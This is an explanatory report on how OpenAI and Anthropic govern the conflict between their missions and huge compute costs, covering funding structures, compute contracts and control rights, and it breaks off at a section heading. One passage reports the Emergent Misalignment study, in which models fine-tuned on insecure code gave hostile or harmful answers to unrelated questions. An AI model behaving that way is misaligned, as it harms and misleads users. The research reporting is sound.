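# How AI labs govern the trade-off between their mission and the cost of computing power

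## Why a lab's mission and its computing bill conflict

A frontier lab is a company that trains frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models at a given time. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are the two best-known independent labs. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI teams do the same work inside large companies that earn most of their money from other businesses, and xAI is a newer rival. Several of these labs say their mission is to benefit humanity. They also need enormous amounts of compute, the computing power used to develop and run models, and they buy much of it with money from investors who expect a return. The mission and the return are usually compatible, but they conflict when the choice that serves the mission costs the investors money, and it then matters a great deal who has the power to choose.

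### The missions

OpenAI's *Our structure* gives the company's mission as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that appoints the company's board, uses the same wording for its own mission.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition, and OpenAI has published two. Its Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* defines it more loosely, as systems "generally smarter than humans". An economist could at least try to check the Charter's definition against a list of jobs, but nobody could name the date on which the looser one was met. In a post about its corporate structure, OpenAI (2024) wrote that it had come to think of the mission as a continuous objective rather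 than as building any single system. A mission with no end point sets no limit on how much compute the lab needs to buy.

Anthropic's purpose is written into its certificate of incorporation, the founding document a company files with the state. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its October 2026 application to sell shares to the public, gives that purpose as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. The wording has changed once. The 2021 certificate, quoted by the software developer Willison (2026), committed the company to developing AI for humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement". On its website, Anthropic (2026) describes the purpose more plainly as securing the benefits of AI and mitigating its risks.

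OpenAI's mission describes an outcome for the world, and under its Charter the company would consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped someone else achieve that outcome. Anthropic's mission describes how to carry out an activity, so building advanced AI is already part of its purpose. If the missions are read literally, OpenAI could serve its mission without training the largest models, which would be harder for Anthropic. In practice, both companies have concluded that they must work at the frontier.

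### From compute to control

More capable models have so far needed more compute. According to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the computation behind the largest models was growing tenfold a year by the mid-2010s. In 2019 several of Anthropic's future founders worked out scaling laws, which describe how models improve predictably as they get larger and train on more data. OpenAI recalled that in 2015 its researchers thought progress depended more on the ideas of top researchers than on supercomputers, but that they changed their minds within a few years. Since 2024 reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, have increased the compute that labs use for inference, which means running a finished model for users. Labs also have far more users to serve. In a letter that OpenAI (2025) published, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that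 making its services available to all of humanity might eventually take trillions of dollars.

This link is an observed pattern and could weaken. Anthropic listed data, computation and better algorithms as ingredients of progress, and a lab that found methods that needed much less computation could do more with the chips it had. But it would probably still face rivals that learned the same methods and owned more chips.

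Labs need outside money to buy compute on this scale. OpenAI collected $137 million in cash donations as a nonprofit, and in 2019 it estimated that AGI would take about $10 billion. That estimate now looks small beside Anthropic's compute commitments alone, which the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) puts at roughly $800 billion in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. A compute commitment is a contract to buy or lease capacity for years ahead, and the lab owes much of the price whether or not it uses the chips. Revenue can cover part of the bill, but by Mowshowitz's reading Anthropic's positive cash flow in the first half of 2026 was $3.9 billion, a small fraction of what it has committed to spend. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) conceded that OpenAI looks "weird" for buying huge amounts of compute on relatively small revenue, and defended the purchases as a way to make AI cheap and widely available.

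The contracts also put pressure on a lab to release models on time. The lab owes the money whether or not its sales arrive on schedule, so a delayed model hurts it even if every shareholder is patient.

In return for their money, lenders get interest and a repayment date, while shareholders get part of future profits and, in an ordinary company, a vote on who runs it. OpenAI at first offered its investors less than ordinary shareholders get, because it capped their returns and kept a nonprofit in charge. Fortune (2024) reported that the cap and the unusual structure may have deterred some investors. By December 2024, OpenAI had decided that investors would require "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness" (ordinary shares and fewer special arrangements) to supply the sums it now needed.

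These claims can conflict with the mission because much of the harm or good that AI does falls on people who have no contract with the lab. Economists call such effects externalities. In the essay that introduced its trust, Anthropic argues that the general public, unlike customers, workers and suppliers, cannot bargain over the harms it bears. It also argues that the ordinary rules of company control serve the public less well as externalities grow. Its example is a choice between testing a new model carefully for catastrophic risks and being first to market.

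Anthropic and OpenAI both maintain that such conflicts are rare. Anthropic holds that commercial success and public benefit mostly reinforce each other, since safety research needs frontier models and sales help to pay for them. Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, argues similarly in *Built to benefit everyone* that the more the company succeeds, the more the Foundation's shares are worth and the more it can give away. This is sound financially, but it doesn't address cases where the profitable act is itself the dangerous one, because a larger charitable budget would not undo a catastrophic release. The arrangement also gives the Foundation, which is there to restrain the company when necessary, its own interest in a high share price. Sarah Kreps, a Cornell professor, told the Associated Press that the real test comes when public benefit "becomes costly" (*Anthropic promises to pursue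 humanity's benefit*, ABC News, 2026). Most of the difficulty in governing a lab arises at such moments, even if they are rare.

### How a company is governed

Shareholders put money into a company in exchange for shares, and they elect its board of directors. The board chooses and oversees the officers, above all the chief executive, and the officers hire the staff and run the business from day to day. The company's charter, or certificate of incorporation, states its purpose, creates the classes of shares and sets what the holders of each class may vote on.

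A share carries economic rights, a claim on profits, and voting rights, a say in decisions. In a simple company, someone with a tenth of the shares gets a tenth of the profits and a tenth of the votes, but a charter can separate the two rights completely. Under Anthropic's filing, holders of Class N shares, mostly business partners, have the same economic rights as ordinary public shareholders but generally no vote. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body of trustees without a financial stake, holds the Class T shares, which carry no claim on profits but let it elect a majority of the board. A single Class F share, also without a claim on profits, is to give a company formed by the founders 50.1% of the votes on most other matters.

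Confusing a claim on profits with a right to control leads to mistakes about who controls a lab. When OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, its Foundation was left with 26% of the company's equity. But the Foundation appoints every director of the company and can replace them at any time, which no ordinary holder of 26% could do. The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders* infers from the equity share that the nonprofit board had in effect given up nearly three-quarters of its control, when it had given up a larger claim on the profits. The Fletcher School's worry has some merit in a looser sense, since a board that needs another round of funding from the other owners has reason to listen to them, whatever the charter provides.

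Directors also have legal duties, called fiduciary duties. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves and decide attentively, and the duty of loyalty requires them to put the interests they serve ahead of their own. In a typical corporation, directors owe these duties to the shareholders. A nonprofit has no shareholders, and its directors owe the duties to its charitable purposes. Usually only fellow directors and the state's attorney general can sue to enforce them. OpenAI's company and Anthropic are both now public benefit corporations (PBCs), which are for-profit companies whose directors must balance profit, the interests of the people the company affects and a stated public purpose.

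The duties leave directors more freedom than people often suppose. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter that the Harvard Law Review published in 2025, explains that courts apply the business judgment rule, under which they do not second-guess a decision that directors made with care and without a conflict of interest. An ordinary board could therefore delay a product on safety grounds and would probably win if challenged in court. Directors have less freedom when the company is being sold. The law professor Stavros Gadinis told ABC News that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing Elon Musk's offer, even if they thought he was the wrong owner for a public forum, because the price was so far above what their advisers thought the company was worth.

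Shareholders' control over who sits on the board probably influences directors' everyday decisions more than the threat of a lawsuit does. Anthropic points out that only shareholders can elect, remove or sue directors, and that directors often receive part of their pay in shares. Directors may therefore have strong personal reasons to put shareholders first, even when they are free to consider the public interest.

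Shareholders can erode a company's mission without being greedy. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales described this process in 2017 and named it amoral drift. Suppose a listed company forgoes some profit to keep a social commitment. A bidder who plans to drop the commitment offers to buy the company at a higher price. Each shareholder knows that one small holding will not decide the outcome, feels little responsibility for it, and sells, even if they would have preferred the company to stay as it was. The directors foresee this and drop the commitment themselves to keep their seats. Hart and Zingales add that boards tend to believe the law obliges them to maximize shareholder value, so the drift can occur without a bidder. The remedies the two economists consider all move power from dispersed shareholders to the board or to one controlling owner.

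### Three ways to ease the conflict

A lab can try to keep its computing bill from conflicting with its mission by buying less compute, raising money on terms that give investors fewer claims, or preventing investors from gaining control. Labs can combine these methods, and OpenAI and Anthropic have each used more than one.

A lab that buys less compute needs much less money, but it falls behind the frontier, where it has less influence over how AI develops and less access to the models whose dangers most need study. How much this matters depends on whether a lab must be at the frontier to do any good. OpenAI asserts in its Charter that it must, because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". Anthropic made a more detailed case in 2023, arguing that the most serious problems might appear only in systems near human level, that some safety techniques work only on large models,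 and that convincing evidence of danger would also have to come from such models. It admitted that this creates a "difficult trade-off", since safety-minded research can speed up the arrival of dangerous technology. These are good reasons to have access to frontier models, but weaker reasons to build them and still weaker reasons to sell them, except that sales pay for the access. OpenAI's Charter also contains the extreme form of buying less, a commitment to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first and to assist it instead.

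A lab can raise money that gives funders fewer claims on it through donations, non-voting shares, or capped profit. OpenAI used capped profit from 2019 to 2025, limiting investors' returns and assigning any excess to the nonprofit. Less money is available on these terms, so a lab that insists on them may raise too little to keep up. OpenAI abandoned the cap but kept the nonprofit in control, and Anthropic has business partners who hold non-voting shares. This suggests that large investors may accept having no vote more readily than a limit on their returns. But two companies in a boom are weak evidence, and OpenAI attributes its decision to keep nonprofit control to talks with civic leaders and two state attorneys general.

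A lab can keep control out of investors' hands by giving a mission guardian power to override them for the sake of the mission. The guardian is a person or body that investors do not choose. The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's trust both have this role. However, guardians who are not accountable to investors may not be accountable to anyone, and investors may pay less for shares in a company they cannot control.

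*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* also warns that shareholders may be the wrong people to guard against. AI labs depend on scarce researchers and a few suppliers of computing power, and they have given both groups large stakes in future profits. The chapter calls these groups "superstakeholders" and predicts that they will push labs toward profit even where shareholders cannot. Its main evidence is the week in November 2023 when OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman, then took him back after employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's investor and supplier. One episode cannot establish a general rule, and the staff may have had motives besides money. But the episode does show that a board with full legal control can still be forced to reverse a decision, so protecting a lab's mission takes more than sound legal documents.

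Anyone designing such a lab, or judging one, therefore has to answer these questions, roughly in this order:

1. How much compute does the mission need, both to train models and to serve users?
2. Who will pay for it, and what will each funder get in return?
3. Which legal form should the company take, and how should its charter state the mission?
4. Who elects and removes the directors: a nonprofit parent, a trust, the founders or the investors?
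5. Can the mission guardians use their power when staff, suppliers and investors all oppose them?
6. Who divides the compute inside the lab between products, more capable models and safety research?
7. When should the lab hold back a model or a training run, and who bears the cost?
8. Who outside the company can make it keep its commitments?

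## Working out how much computing the mission needs

Neither OpenAI's mission nor Anthropic's implies a particular amount of compute. A lab that wants only to study dangerous models needs much less than one that wants to build them before its rivals do, and a lab that hopes to serve everyone on Earth needs even more. The two companies' spending and signed contracts are the best evidence of how much compute they have decided they need.

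### What the labs spend and owe

Economists have closely studied the cost of the final training run that produces a frontier model, which is one part of a lab's computing costs. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman, Fattorini and colleagues, 2024), from the research group Epoch AI, estimated what these runs cost in chips and electricity, counting chip costs only for the part of the chips' working life that each run used up. It found that the cost had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016, or roughly 80-fold over five years. At that rate, the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

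A billion dollars is now a small part of a lab's spending. *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 and took in $13 billion. Research and development alone cost about $19 billion, more than all of OpenAI's revenue. That revenue exceeded OpenAI's $10 billion target, so weak sales don't explain the gap.

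Most of what OpenAI will pay in future is committed in contracts that do not appear on its balance sheet. At the end of March 2026 the company had no debt, and it had spent just $46 million on buildings and equipment that quarter. *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (Dina, 2026), which draws on The Information's review of the accounts, reports that the company had also signed about $665 billion of purchase commitments, mostly for compute. Accountants generally do not record a promise to buy a service as debt until the supplier has delivered the service.

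The totals given for OpenAI differ widely and measure different things. In November 2025 Altman spoke of about $1.4 trillion over eight years, which appears to have included announced deals that were not yet binding. In February 2026 CNBC reported that OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of compute spending by 2030, which was a plan. The $665 billion is what OpenAI had signed. The drop from $1.4 trillion is therefore not evidence that OpenAI canceled anything, but it is a reason to distrust announcements as a guide to what a lab owes.

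Anthropic's finances look stronger. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, 14 times that of a year earlier, according to Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026). *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that compute and infrastructure took 55% of that revenue, down from 160% of revenue in 2025. Tully puts the company's cash and short-term investments at $122 billion, while Mowshowitz puts them at $131 billion. In November Anthropic completed its stock market listing, in which investors bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion in total (Anthropic, 2026).

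Even so, Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third, although revenue rose to nearly $17.0 billion, according to the amended prospectus cited in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic attributed the loss mainly to the $5.0 billion it spent on compute under short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than capacity it reserves for several years. A further $2.0 billion was a non-cash charge for a donation-matching program. Reserving too little compute is therefore expensive too, which is part of why labs sign such long contracts.

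### Reconciling Anthropic's totals

Published figures for Anthropic's commitments run from $417 billion to $900.9 billion. Most of the spread comes from what each one counts.

Anthropic has two main kinds of contract. In a purchase commitment, it promises to buy at least a certain amount of cloud computing, and in a lease, it rents chips or data centers for a fixed term. By Global Data Center Hub's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic had about $265.6 billion of minimum purchases still to make on June 30, 2026, and about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun. After that date, it signed or amended agreements worth about $245 billion more. These figures sum to $832 billion, close to Mowshowitz's rough figure of $800 billion, but Global Data Center Hub warns against simply adding them because the prospectus's measures overlap.

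Anthropic's October prospectus left the combined total for purchases and leases blank. On November 2, the company gave the total as $895.4 billion. A second amendment on November 10 raised it to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

It is less clear what the $417 billion covers. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) calls it future compute and infrastructure leases. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes a set of deals that start in 2026 or 2027 and last between one and 20 years, and dates them to December 31, 2025. That date can hardly be right, because Anthropic's purchase commitments and unstarted leases at the end of 2025 came to at most $105 billion. Anthropic probably signed the deals later. Either way, the $417 billion covers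 only one group of contracts.

Tully and Kahn give two more totals. Tully adds up seven large contracts. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, adds chip leasing to cloud purchases.

| Figure | What it counts | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $417 billion | Deals that start in 2026 or 2027 | Hoffman and colleagues; Forlini |
| $542–567 billion | The same deals, plus an estimate of $125–150 billion for capacity in 2028–2031 | Forlini |
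| $630 billion | Seven large contracts, 70% of their value non-cancellable | Tully |
| Up to $750 billion | At least $475 billion of cloud purchases, plus chip leases | Kahn |
| About $800 billion | A rough total from the October prospectus | Mowshowitz |
| $895.4 billion | All purchases and leases, November 2 amendment | Rijo |
| $900.9 billion | All purchases and leases, November 10 amendment | EconoTimes |

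The last figure is the one to use, since it is Anthropic's own and the most recent. It is larger than OpenAI's $665 billion, but OpenAI's figure dates from March, when Anthropic's commitments were also much smaller. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of its total by the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045.

### Why the bill rises while AI gets cheaper

These sums seem odd given another of Epoch AI's findings. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, published in September 2026, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months. If a lab's needs stayed fixed, its bill should be falling sharply.

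A lab's computing needs change over time, partly because cheaper AI attracts more use. If the cost of a task falls to a thirteenth and customers run 26 times as many tasks, the lab's bill for inference doubles. Something like this seems to be happening at Anthropic, whose third-quarter revenue was about 12 times what it was a year earlier. The company told investors that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment", with more demand than it could serve, and that it has underestimated its computing needs.

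Epoch AI's 13-fold figure describes the cost of matching an old result, while a frontier lab spends its training budget on getting new ones. The lab could keep its current model and benefit from falling costs, but its rivals' costs would fall too. Within a year or so, a competitor could offer the same ability for perhaps a thirteenth of the cost, and the lab would have to cut its price to match. A lab that depends on sales therefore can't keep much of the saving and has to spend it on a better model.

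Experiments are the least visible part of a lab's computing costs. OpenAI spent $19 billion on research in 2025, many times the cost of any single training run on Epoch AI's trend. Salaries account for some of the difference, but a good deal of it must be compute for testing ideas, including the many that fail. Cheaper computing makes more of these tests worth running. AI that can do research would probably increase the number further, because a lab with thousands of automated researchers would be limited by its chips rather than its staff. Anthropic seems to be close to this point. Rijo quotes a warning in its amended prospectus that the company "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI.

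The cost of computing therefore depends heavily on how soon a lab needs a given level of ability. Last year's abilities would be cheap, but a lab that must have next year's has to pay whatever it costs to work at the frontier by then.

### Whether the mission needs a place at the frontier

The labs' research argument is also a reason not to wait. If the worst dangers appear only in the strongest models, as Anthropic argued in 2023, a lab that stays a year behind will be studying dangers already present in models its rivals have released to the public.

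Critics can answer that much valuable safety research needs little compute. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues (2025) took existing models and trained them a little further on about 6,000 examples of insecure code. The models then gave hostile or harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. The researchers got this important and unexpected result about how training can go wrong without building a frontier model. They used OpenAI's fine-tuning service and models that anyone can download. But the effect was among the strongest in GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, which the team could study only because OpenAI had built it and sold access to it.

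Outsiders can have some access to frontier models without training their own, and Anthropic has agreed to let evaluators work inside the company. But a lab can withdraw such access, and outsiders seldom see a model while it is still being trained, so a lab's own safety team has a real advantage. One or two careful labs at the frontier could provide that advantage, and it is little help in deciding how large they should be or how many customers they should serve.

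The labs also hope to influence how other companies behave and what laws governments pass. There is some evidence that they do. Anthropic published its safety framework, a policy on which safeguards it requires before it trains or releases more dangerous models, in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own within about eight months. Rivals may take a policy more seriously when a direct competitor has shown that it can operate under it. But the nonprofit ARC Evals, now called METR, helped develop the idea without training frontier models, and the British government was asking companies for such policies at the time. Lawmakers also have reason to discount the advice of a company with hundreds of billions of dollars of compute on order, because it has a strong interest in what the law allows it to do with that compute.

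The remaining argument is probably the one that persuades most people who work at these labs: if we don't lead, someone worse will. It assumes that a lab's withdrawal would hardly slow progress at the frontier, because rivals would hire its staff and take over its chips, and that the lab behaves better than whoever would replace it, even when that is expensive. The first claim is fairly plausible for any single lab, since several well-funded companies are at the frontier. The second is much harder to establish in advance, and a lab's good intentions are weak evidence for it because its competitors profess them too.

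History partly supports the critics. OpenAI's founders started it in 2015 partly because they worried about Google's lead, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in part over how it was handling safety. Each group thought the field needed a more careful competitor, and each added to the competition. Defenders can reply that Google and others would have built large models anyway, which can't be tested. But every entrant can argue that the field needs a more careful competitor, and if they all act on that argument, the race gets faster even though each of them would prefer it slower.

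Anthropic conceded in 2023 that its work might speed up AI development. Its prospectus makes the concession look more serious. Mowshowitz reads it as saying that the core of the business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. A lab with that plan is trying to push the frontier forward, not just keep pace so that it can study the dangers. Mowshowitz also takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does. This may now be a little too strong, because on November 30 Anthropic announced a delay of at least six weeks to its next large training run. The usual argument against slowing down alone is that it only changes who is in front. That argument has some force against a long pause by one lab, but it also implies that a lab's reason for racing disappears if its rivals can be persuaded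 to stop. A lab that sincerely holds this view should therefore be working hard for an agreement.

Another objection is that the argument sets no limit on spending. If the mission requires a place at the frontier, and the price of that place more than doubles each year, there is no sum at which the lab should conclude that the mission has become too expensive. In 2019 OpenAI estimated that reaching AGI would cost $10 billion, and it has since signed contracts for more than 60 times as much. Anthropic's commitments rose more than eightfold between the end of 2025 and November 2026. The argument would have justified each of these totals equally well, so it cannot have determined any of them.

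A lab could fix this by setting a limit. It might aim to stay within a few months of the best model without trying to overtake it, or say in advance what evidence would lead it to stop buying compute. OpenAI's promise to assist a safety-conscious project that gets close to AGI first is a limit of this kind, although it depends on another project's success. Amodei has described a financial limit. According to EconoTimes, he said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans its purchases around a forecast near the 10th percentile, which growth would fall below only about one time in ten. That rule protects the company from bankruptcy, but it permits larger purchases whenever sales forecasts improve, whether or not more compute would still serve the mission.

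On October 8, 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, appealed directly to the labs' employees in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. His position is more radical than asking the labs to buy fewer chips, because he denies that careful people do enough good inside them to justify staying. The employees he is addressing are also hard to replace, since skilled researchers are scarce and a lab that wants to be known for safety needs some who believe in it.

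If only the safety-minded employees leave, the lab loses the people most likely to object to a reckless decision. Those who remain will be less worried on average, and the lab may become more dangerous without becoming much slower. One resignation probably does little, since the lab can hire someone else, but a large group has real power, as the reversal of Altman's dismissal showed. Its members can use that power while still employed by threatening to resign, and whether they should stay depends on whether they would ever carry out the threat. Someone who has stopped a bad release has a good reason to stay, but someone who has objected often for years without changing anything has a good reason to take Bengio's advice and leave.

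These arguments give a lab little guidance about how much compute it needs. The difference in scale between a research lab with access to strong models and a company with $900 billion of contracts comes mostly from the decision to compete for customers, because competing takes far more compute than safety research does.

### The revenue that the contracts require

Once a lab has signed for the compute, it has also settled roughly how much it must sell. Let *C* be the payments due in a year and *s* the share of revenue that the lab can spend on compute after paying for everything else. To break even, it needs revenue of

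*R* = *C* / *s*.

Anthropic owes $70.7 billion under its compute contracts in the 12 months after September 30, 2026. In the first half of the year, it spent 55% of its revenue on compute and came close to breaking even, with an operating loss of $693 million. If that share holds, it needs $70.7 billion ÷ 0.55, or about $129 billion, in revenue over those 12 months. That is nearly twice its third-quarter revenue rate of about $68 billion a year. Revenue at the third-quarter rate would fall slightly short of the contract payments alone, before staff, marketing and other expenses.

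If the $451.6 billion due by the end of 2030 includes the first year's $70.7 billion, about $381 billion falls due in the 39 months after that, and the average rises to $117 billion a year. At the same 55%, Anthropic would need annual revenue of about $213 billion.

The answer is sensitive to *s*, the share of sales spent on compute. If salaries and other costs grow more slowly than sales, the lab can raise that share, and at 70% the first year's requirement drops to about $101 billion. Anthropic could also lower the requirement by cancelling some contracts, since about 30% of the value of the seven that Tully examined is cancellable. But it will almost certainly sign new ones, which would raise the requirement.

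If growth stopped and revenue stayed at $68 billion, Anthropic could put about $37 billion a year toward compute. That would leave it roughly $33 billion short in the first year and $80 billion short in each year after that. Tully expected the share sale to lift its reserves to well over $200 billion, and $200 billion would cover the gap until about the autumn of 2029. This calculation is crude and treats payments as even, though they will probably rise over time. It suggests that Anthropic could survive a bad year or two but not a permanent halt in growth at its present size.

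Anthropic's customers have not made matching commitments. About 80% of first-half revenue came from businesses that pay according to use, Kahn reports, and many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June Anthropic had about $10.8 billion in contracted sales still to deliver, a small fraction of what it owes its suppliers. It has been offering discounts to customers who commit to a minimum for several years, which would narrow the mismatch. The prospectus states the consequence: "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly".

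Anthropic signed its contracts before it could know what its 2029 models would be able to do or whether they would be safe to sell. If sales fall short, investors have to make up the difference.

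## Raising the money and what each funder gets for it

OpenAI has taken money from almost every kind of funder available to a lab, turning to a new kind whenever the old ones could not provide enough. The newer funders could give more and usually asked for more in return. Anthropic later raised comparable sums, partly from the same companies, on terms that gave its funders less power. Comparing the two labs helps show which of OpenAI's concessions any lab would have to make.

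### Donations and the founders' argument

When OpenAI's founders announced their nonprofit in December 2015, they said its backers had committed $1 billion. They chose that figure partly for how it would sound. In emails that OpenAI has since published, Elon Musk, a co-founder and one of the main donors, told the others that $100 million would sound "hopeless" beside what Google and Facebook were spending. He offered to cover whatever other donors did not provide. The nonprofit received $137 million in cash, about a seventh of the announced sum, and Musk gave less than a third of that cash. Microsoft and Google each added about $50 million in credits or discounts on their cloud services.

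A donor receives no shares, no repayment and no vote, so donations compromise the mission less than any other money a lab can raise. But donors can stop giving, and a lab that depends on a few of them has to keep them happy. OpenAI says that Musk withheld funding in 2017 during an argument over the organization's future, and that another donor, Reid Hoffman, paid salaries in the meantime.

Early in 2017 OpenAI's founders estimated how much compute AGI might take and concluded that they would need billions of dollars a year, far more than they thought a nonprofit could raise. They agreed that OpenAI needed a for-profit company but disagreed about who should control it. Musk wanted a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and to be chief executive. In September 2017 Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, two of the other founders, objected in an email that this could leave him with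 "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". In the same email they questioned why Altman wanted so much to be chief executive. Musk replied that he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying a nonprofit.

Early in 2018 Musk forwarded a proposal for OpenAI to attach itself to his car company, Tesla, and use it as a "cash cow". The others refused, and he left the board that February. In December he wrote that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it."

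OpenAI published these emails during a dispute with Musk, who had sued over its change of structure, and the ones it chose support its side. Still, everyone involved thought donations were inadequate, so the messages are hard to read as a quarrel between people who wanted a charity and people who wanted a business. Musk's plan would have paid for the compute by giving Musk control, and the Tesla plan would have given control to a carmaker whose shareholders had never agreed to OpenAI's mission. The remaining founders needed investors who would supply billions without taking control.

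### Capped profit

In March 2019 OpenAI set up a company, controlled by its nonprofit, that could sell shares to investors and grant them to staff. Investors in the first round could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and any profit beyond that belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI expected to offer later investors lower multiples because they would be taking less risk. It also warned investors that they might never see a return, and advised them to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

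A cap of 100 times the investment looks generous, since very few startup investments return that much. It would matter only if OpenAI built something like AGI and earned an enormous income from it, which was the case the founders wanted to provide for. Both sides could accept the cap because they disagreed about how likely that was. Most investors in 2019 probably thought it remote, so they gave up little by agreeing, while the nonprofit believed it had secured something valuable. As investors came to share OpenAI's expectations, they expected to lose more money to the cap and had more reason to want it gone.

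The cap was also easier to change than its name suggests. Press reports from 2023 said that OpenAI had agreed to let its caps rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a cap would double in less than four years and hardly limit anything after a few decades.

### Microsoft's money and the AGI clause

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, another $2 billion by 2021 and about $10 billion more from January 2023. Much of this was credit on Azure, its cloud service. Credits suit both the investor and the lab. Suppose a cloud company buys $1 billion of a lab's shares with credits for computing that costs $600 million to provide. It spends $400 million less than if it had paid cash, and it can record revenue as the lab uses the credits. The lab gets compute without raising cash, but it can't use the credits at a cheaper supplier, and its engineers gradually build their software around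 one company's machines.

Fortune described the financial terms in January 2023. Once OpenAI's first investors had recovered their money, Microsoft was to receive 75% of profits until it had earned back $13 billion, and then 49% until it had earned $92 billion. Other investors and employees would also receive 49%, until they had earned about $150 billion. That left the nonprofit with 2% of profits until the others reached their caps, after which it would receive their portion too. Microsoft also became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and obtained a license to use its technology in Microsoft products.

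The license covered only technology that fell short of AGI, and the nonprofit's board would decide when OpenAI had reached AGI. This limit was meant to keep the most powerful systems from a company that existed to make money. A cap on profits could not do this, because an investor might use a dangerous system recklessly long before reaching its cap.

OpenAI's definition of AGI was vague, so any declaration under the clause would probably have led to a lawsuit. A declaration would also have freed OpenAI from obligations to its largest partner, which gave the company a commercial reason to make one early. In December 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had tried to fix the vagueness by agreeing to treat AGI as a system capable of earning the maximum profits owed to early investors, about $100 billion. That is easier to measure, but it has little to do with danger. A system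 could help someone build a biological weapon without being able to earn $100 billion, and under this test Microsoft would have kept its rights to that system.

Microsoft and OpenAI rewrote their agreement in October 2025. An independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would last until 2032 even if the panel confirmed one. OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, and in exchange Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's computing contracts, so OpenAI could buy freely from others. In April 2026 the companies amended the terms again and made Microsoft's license nonexclusive. OpenAI will pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total, regardless of OpenAI's technological progress.

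These changes gave OpenAI considerable commercial freedom. They also protect the mission in one respect, because a lab with several suppliers is harder for any one of them to pressure. But OpenAI gave up the only term that would have kept its most capable models from Microsoft, its largest corporate investor. The board may still refuse to release a model on safety grounds, but it can no longer rely on the contract to keep Microsoft from using the models OpenAI does release.

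### Anthropic's money from Amazon and Google

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, an early investor in Anthropic, paid about $500 million in 2022 for shares without votes. FTX collapsed within months, and in 2024 its administrators sold the shares to repay its customers. Because the shares carried no votes, the sale changed only who would receive some of Anthropic's profits. If they had carried votes, a bankruptcy court would also have been choosing who could vote on the lab's decisions.

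Anthropic used the same approach with much larger companies. Google invested more than $3 billion between 2023 and early 2025, and court filings showed that it owned about 14% of the company, without voting rights, a board seat or the right to send an observer to board meetings. Amazon invested $8 billion in the same period, mainly through notes that convert into non-voting shares. Both companies sell access to Claude through their clouds and supply chips that Anthropic uses to train it.

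Having two rival suppliers probably protected Anthropic as much as their lack of votes did. Until 2025 OpenAI depended on Microsoft for nearly all its compute, while Anthropic could move work between Amazon's and Google's chips, though doing so took engineering time. Timing also explains some of the difference between the labs. When OpenAI negotiated with Microsoft in 2019, few other companies would have offered $1 billion for such an uncertain project. By 2023, because of ChatGPT, every large cloud company believed it needed a leading lab as a partner, and Anthropic could choose among them. Being funded by a competitor doesn't explain the difference, because Microsoft competes with OpenAI for customers and Google competes with Anthropic.

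Investors still have influence even when their shares carry no votes. In January 2025, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission reported that cloud companies had various contractual rights to consultation, control and exclusivity in their partnerships with AI labs, and that the labs had to spend much of the money they received on their partner's services. In April 2026, Amazon agreed to invest up to $25 billion more in Anthropic, and Google up to $40 billion. Most of each sum depends on later milestones, so although Amazon has no vote on whether Anthropic delays a model, it can withhold money if Anthropic misses a milestone. Anthropic in turn promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years.

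### Money that depended on restructuring

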